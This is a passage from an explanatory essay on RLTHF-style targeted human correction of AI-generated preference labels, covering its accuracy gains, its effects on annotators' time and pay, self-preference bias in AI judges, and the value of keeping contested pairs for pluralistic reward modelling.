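Language models now label many preference datasets, and on ordinary pairs they do it well. In *TaP*, they agreed with the human annotators about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and in one case 90% of the time. The natural division of labour is to have AI label everything and people correct the labels that are probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those labels in this way:

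1. A language model labels every pair, following written criteria.
2. A reward model learns from these labels.
3. For each pair, the program calculates how far the reward model puts the answer with the AI's vote ahead of the other one, and sorts the pairs by this lead.
4. Where the lead is large, the program keeps the AI's label. Where it is strongly negative, the reward model firmly contradicts the label, so the program reverses it without asking anyone.
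5. People label pairs from the region just above that, where the lead is low or slightly negative.
6. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels with a large lead. The program leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between, then returns to step 3.

The method works because a reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share. A label that doesn't fit them is either a mistake or an exception that a person should look at.

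Xu and colleagues tested it on the 161,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and on 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, supplied the first labels.

| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |

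Giving people the same number of randomly chosen pairs barely helped. Targeting raised accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as random selection did for chatbot answers, and 5.3 times as much for summaries. Language models trained on the targeted labels also did better than models trained on human labels for every pair, according to an AI judge.

Human labels alone were not enough. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy on the chatbot answers rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds if the program didn't repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful pairs. With both steps, it reached 87.7%. Timing mattered less, though collecting the labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. Very small batches did not clearly help further, so the researchers recommend about two rounds.

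No person answered any questions in these tests. The researchers took the "human" labels from the original datasets, trained a reward model on them, and reversed every label the model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels for chatbot answers and 20% for summaries. The reversals improved later training, so they probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human errors are mixed in with the hard pairs their method selects. The simulated annotator's advantage in reliability over real ones was therefore greatest on those pairs, where people tend to make mistakes. Real annotators would probably need to label more than 6 or 7% of the pairs to get the same result.

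#### What the division does to the annotators' work

If AI judges the easy pairs, people have less work in total, but each of their questions takes longer on average. Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs, of which 700 take a person 30 seconds each and 300 take two minutes each.

| | Pairs for people | Total time | Average per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People label everything | 1,000 | 15.8 hours | 57 seconds |
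| AI labels the easy pairs | 300 | 10 hours | 120 seconds |

The number of human labels falls by 70%, but labeling time falls by only 37%. An annotator paid 40 cents per pair would therefore earn about $12 an hour instead of $25, so a project that divides the work like this should pay by the hour or raise the price per pair. Without easy questions, annotators are also likely to tire faster and make more mistakes as a result.

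The time saved can still be large. Six per cent of 161,000 pairs is about 9,700. Even at seven minutes each, labelling them would take about 1,100 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole dataset at 57 seconds per pair. But if the pairs were so contentious that each needed three annotators, the total would rise to 3,400 hours, more than for the whole dataset.

People also stop seeing the AI's confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues have users check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to notice that the AI has badly misunderstood the task, but too little to find a bias that affects a few kinds of prompt. Comparing several AI judges is not a reliable substitute, because models can share a mistake. The language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than the people did. Wang and colleagues note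 that GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Mixing a few hundred randomly chosen pairs into the annotators' work would help catch such biases and give people some easier questions.

### What disappears with contested pairs

Dropping pairs that people disagree about makes a dataset cleaner, and is reasonable when the disagreement comes from carelessness or from a question nobody could answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where people had found one answer much better, because the slight preferences were too inconsistent.

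But if annotators disagree because they want different things, filtering removes the evidence that they do. In the necklace example, a developer who keeps only the majority's choice learns whether more people prefer 356 words or 53. It is more useful to know that some people want each, and that the chatbot might ask or let the user choose. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided. In one benchmark, this penalised chatbots for asking the user to clarify a vague request, which is often a sensible response.

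They propose keeping every annotator's judgment and training a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people will disagree about the answer. This model was considerably better than standard ones at telling pairs that people disagree on from pairs they agree on. A learner could use such predictions to ask one annotator about a pair that everyone would judge alike and several about a divisive one.

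Disagreement is also informative only if the answers differ in ways people could disagree about. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), language models tend to produce similar answers to the same prompt, which limits what developers can learn about differing preferences. The paper's dataset, Community Alignment, therefore uses answers that were generated to differ from one another. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in an earlier dataset called PRISM. With that many judgments from each person, developers can begin to tell steady preferences from chance. But ten annotators must do ten times as much reading in total as one, so few projects could use ten for every prompt.
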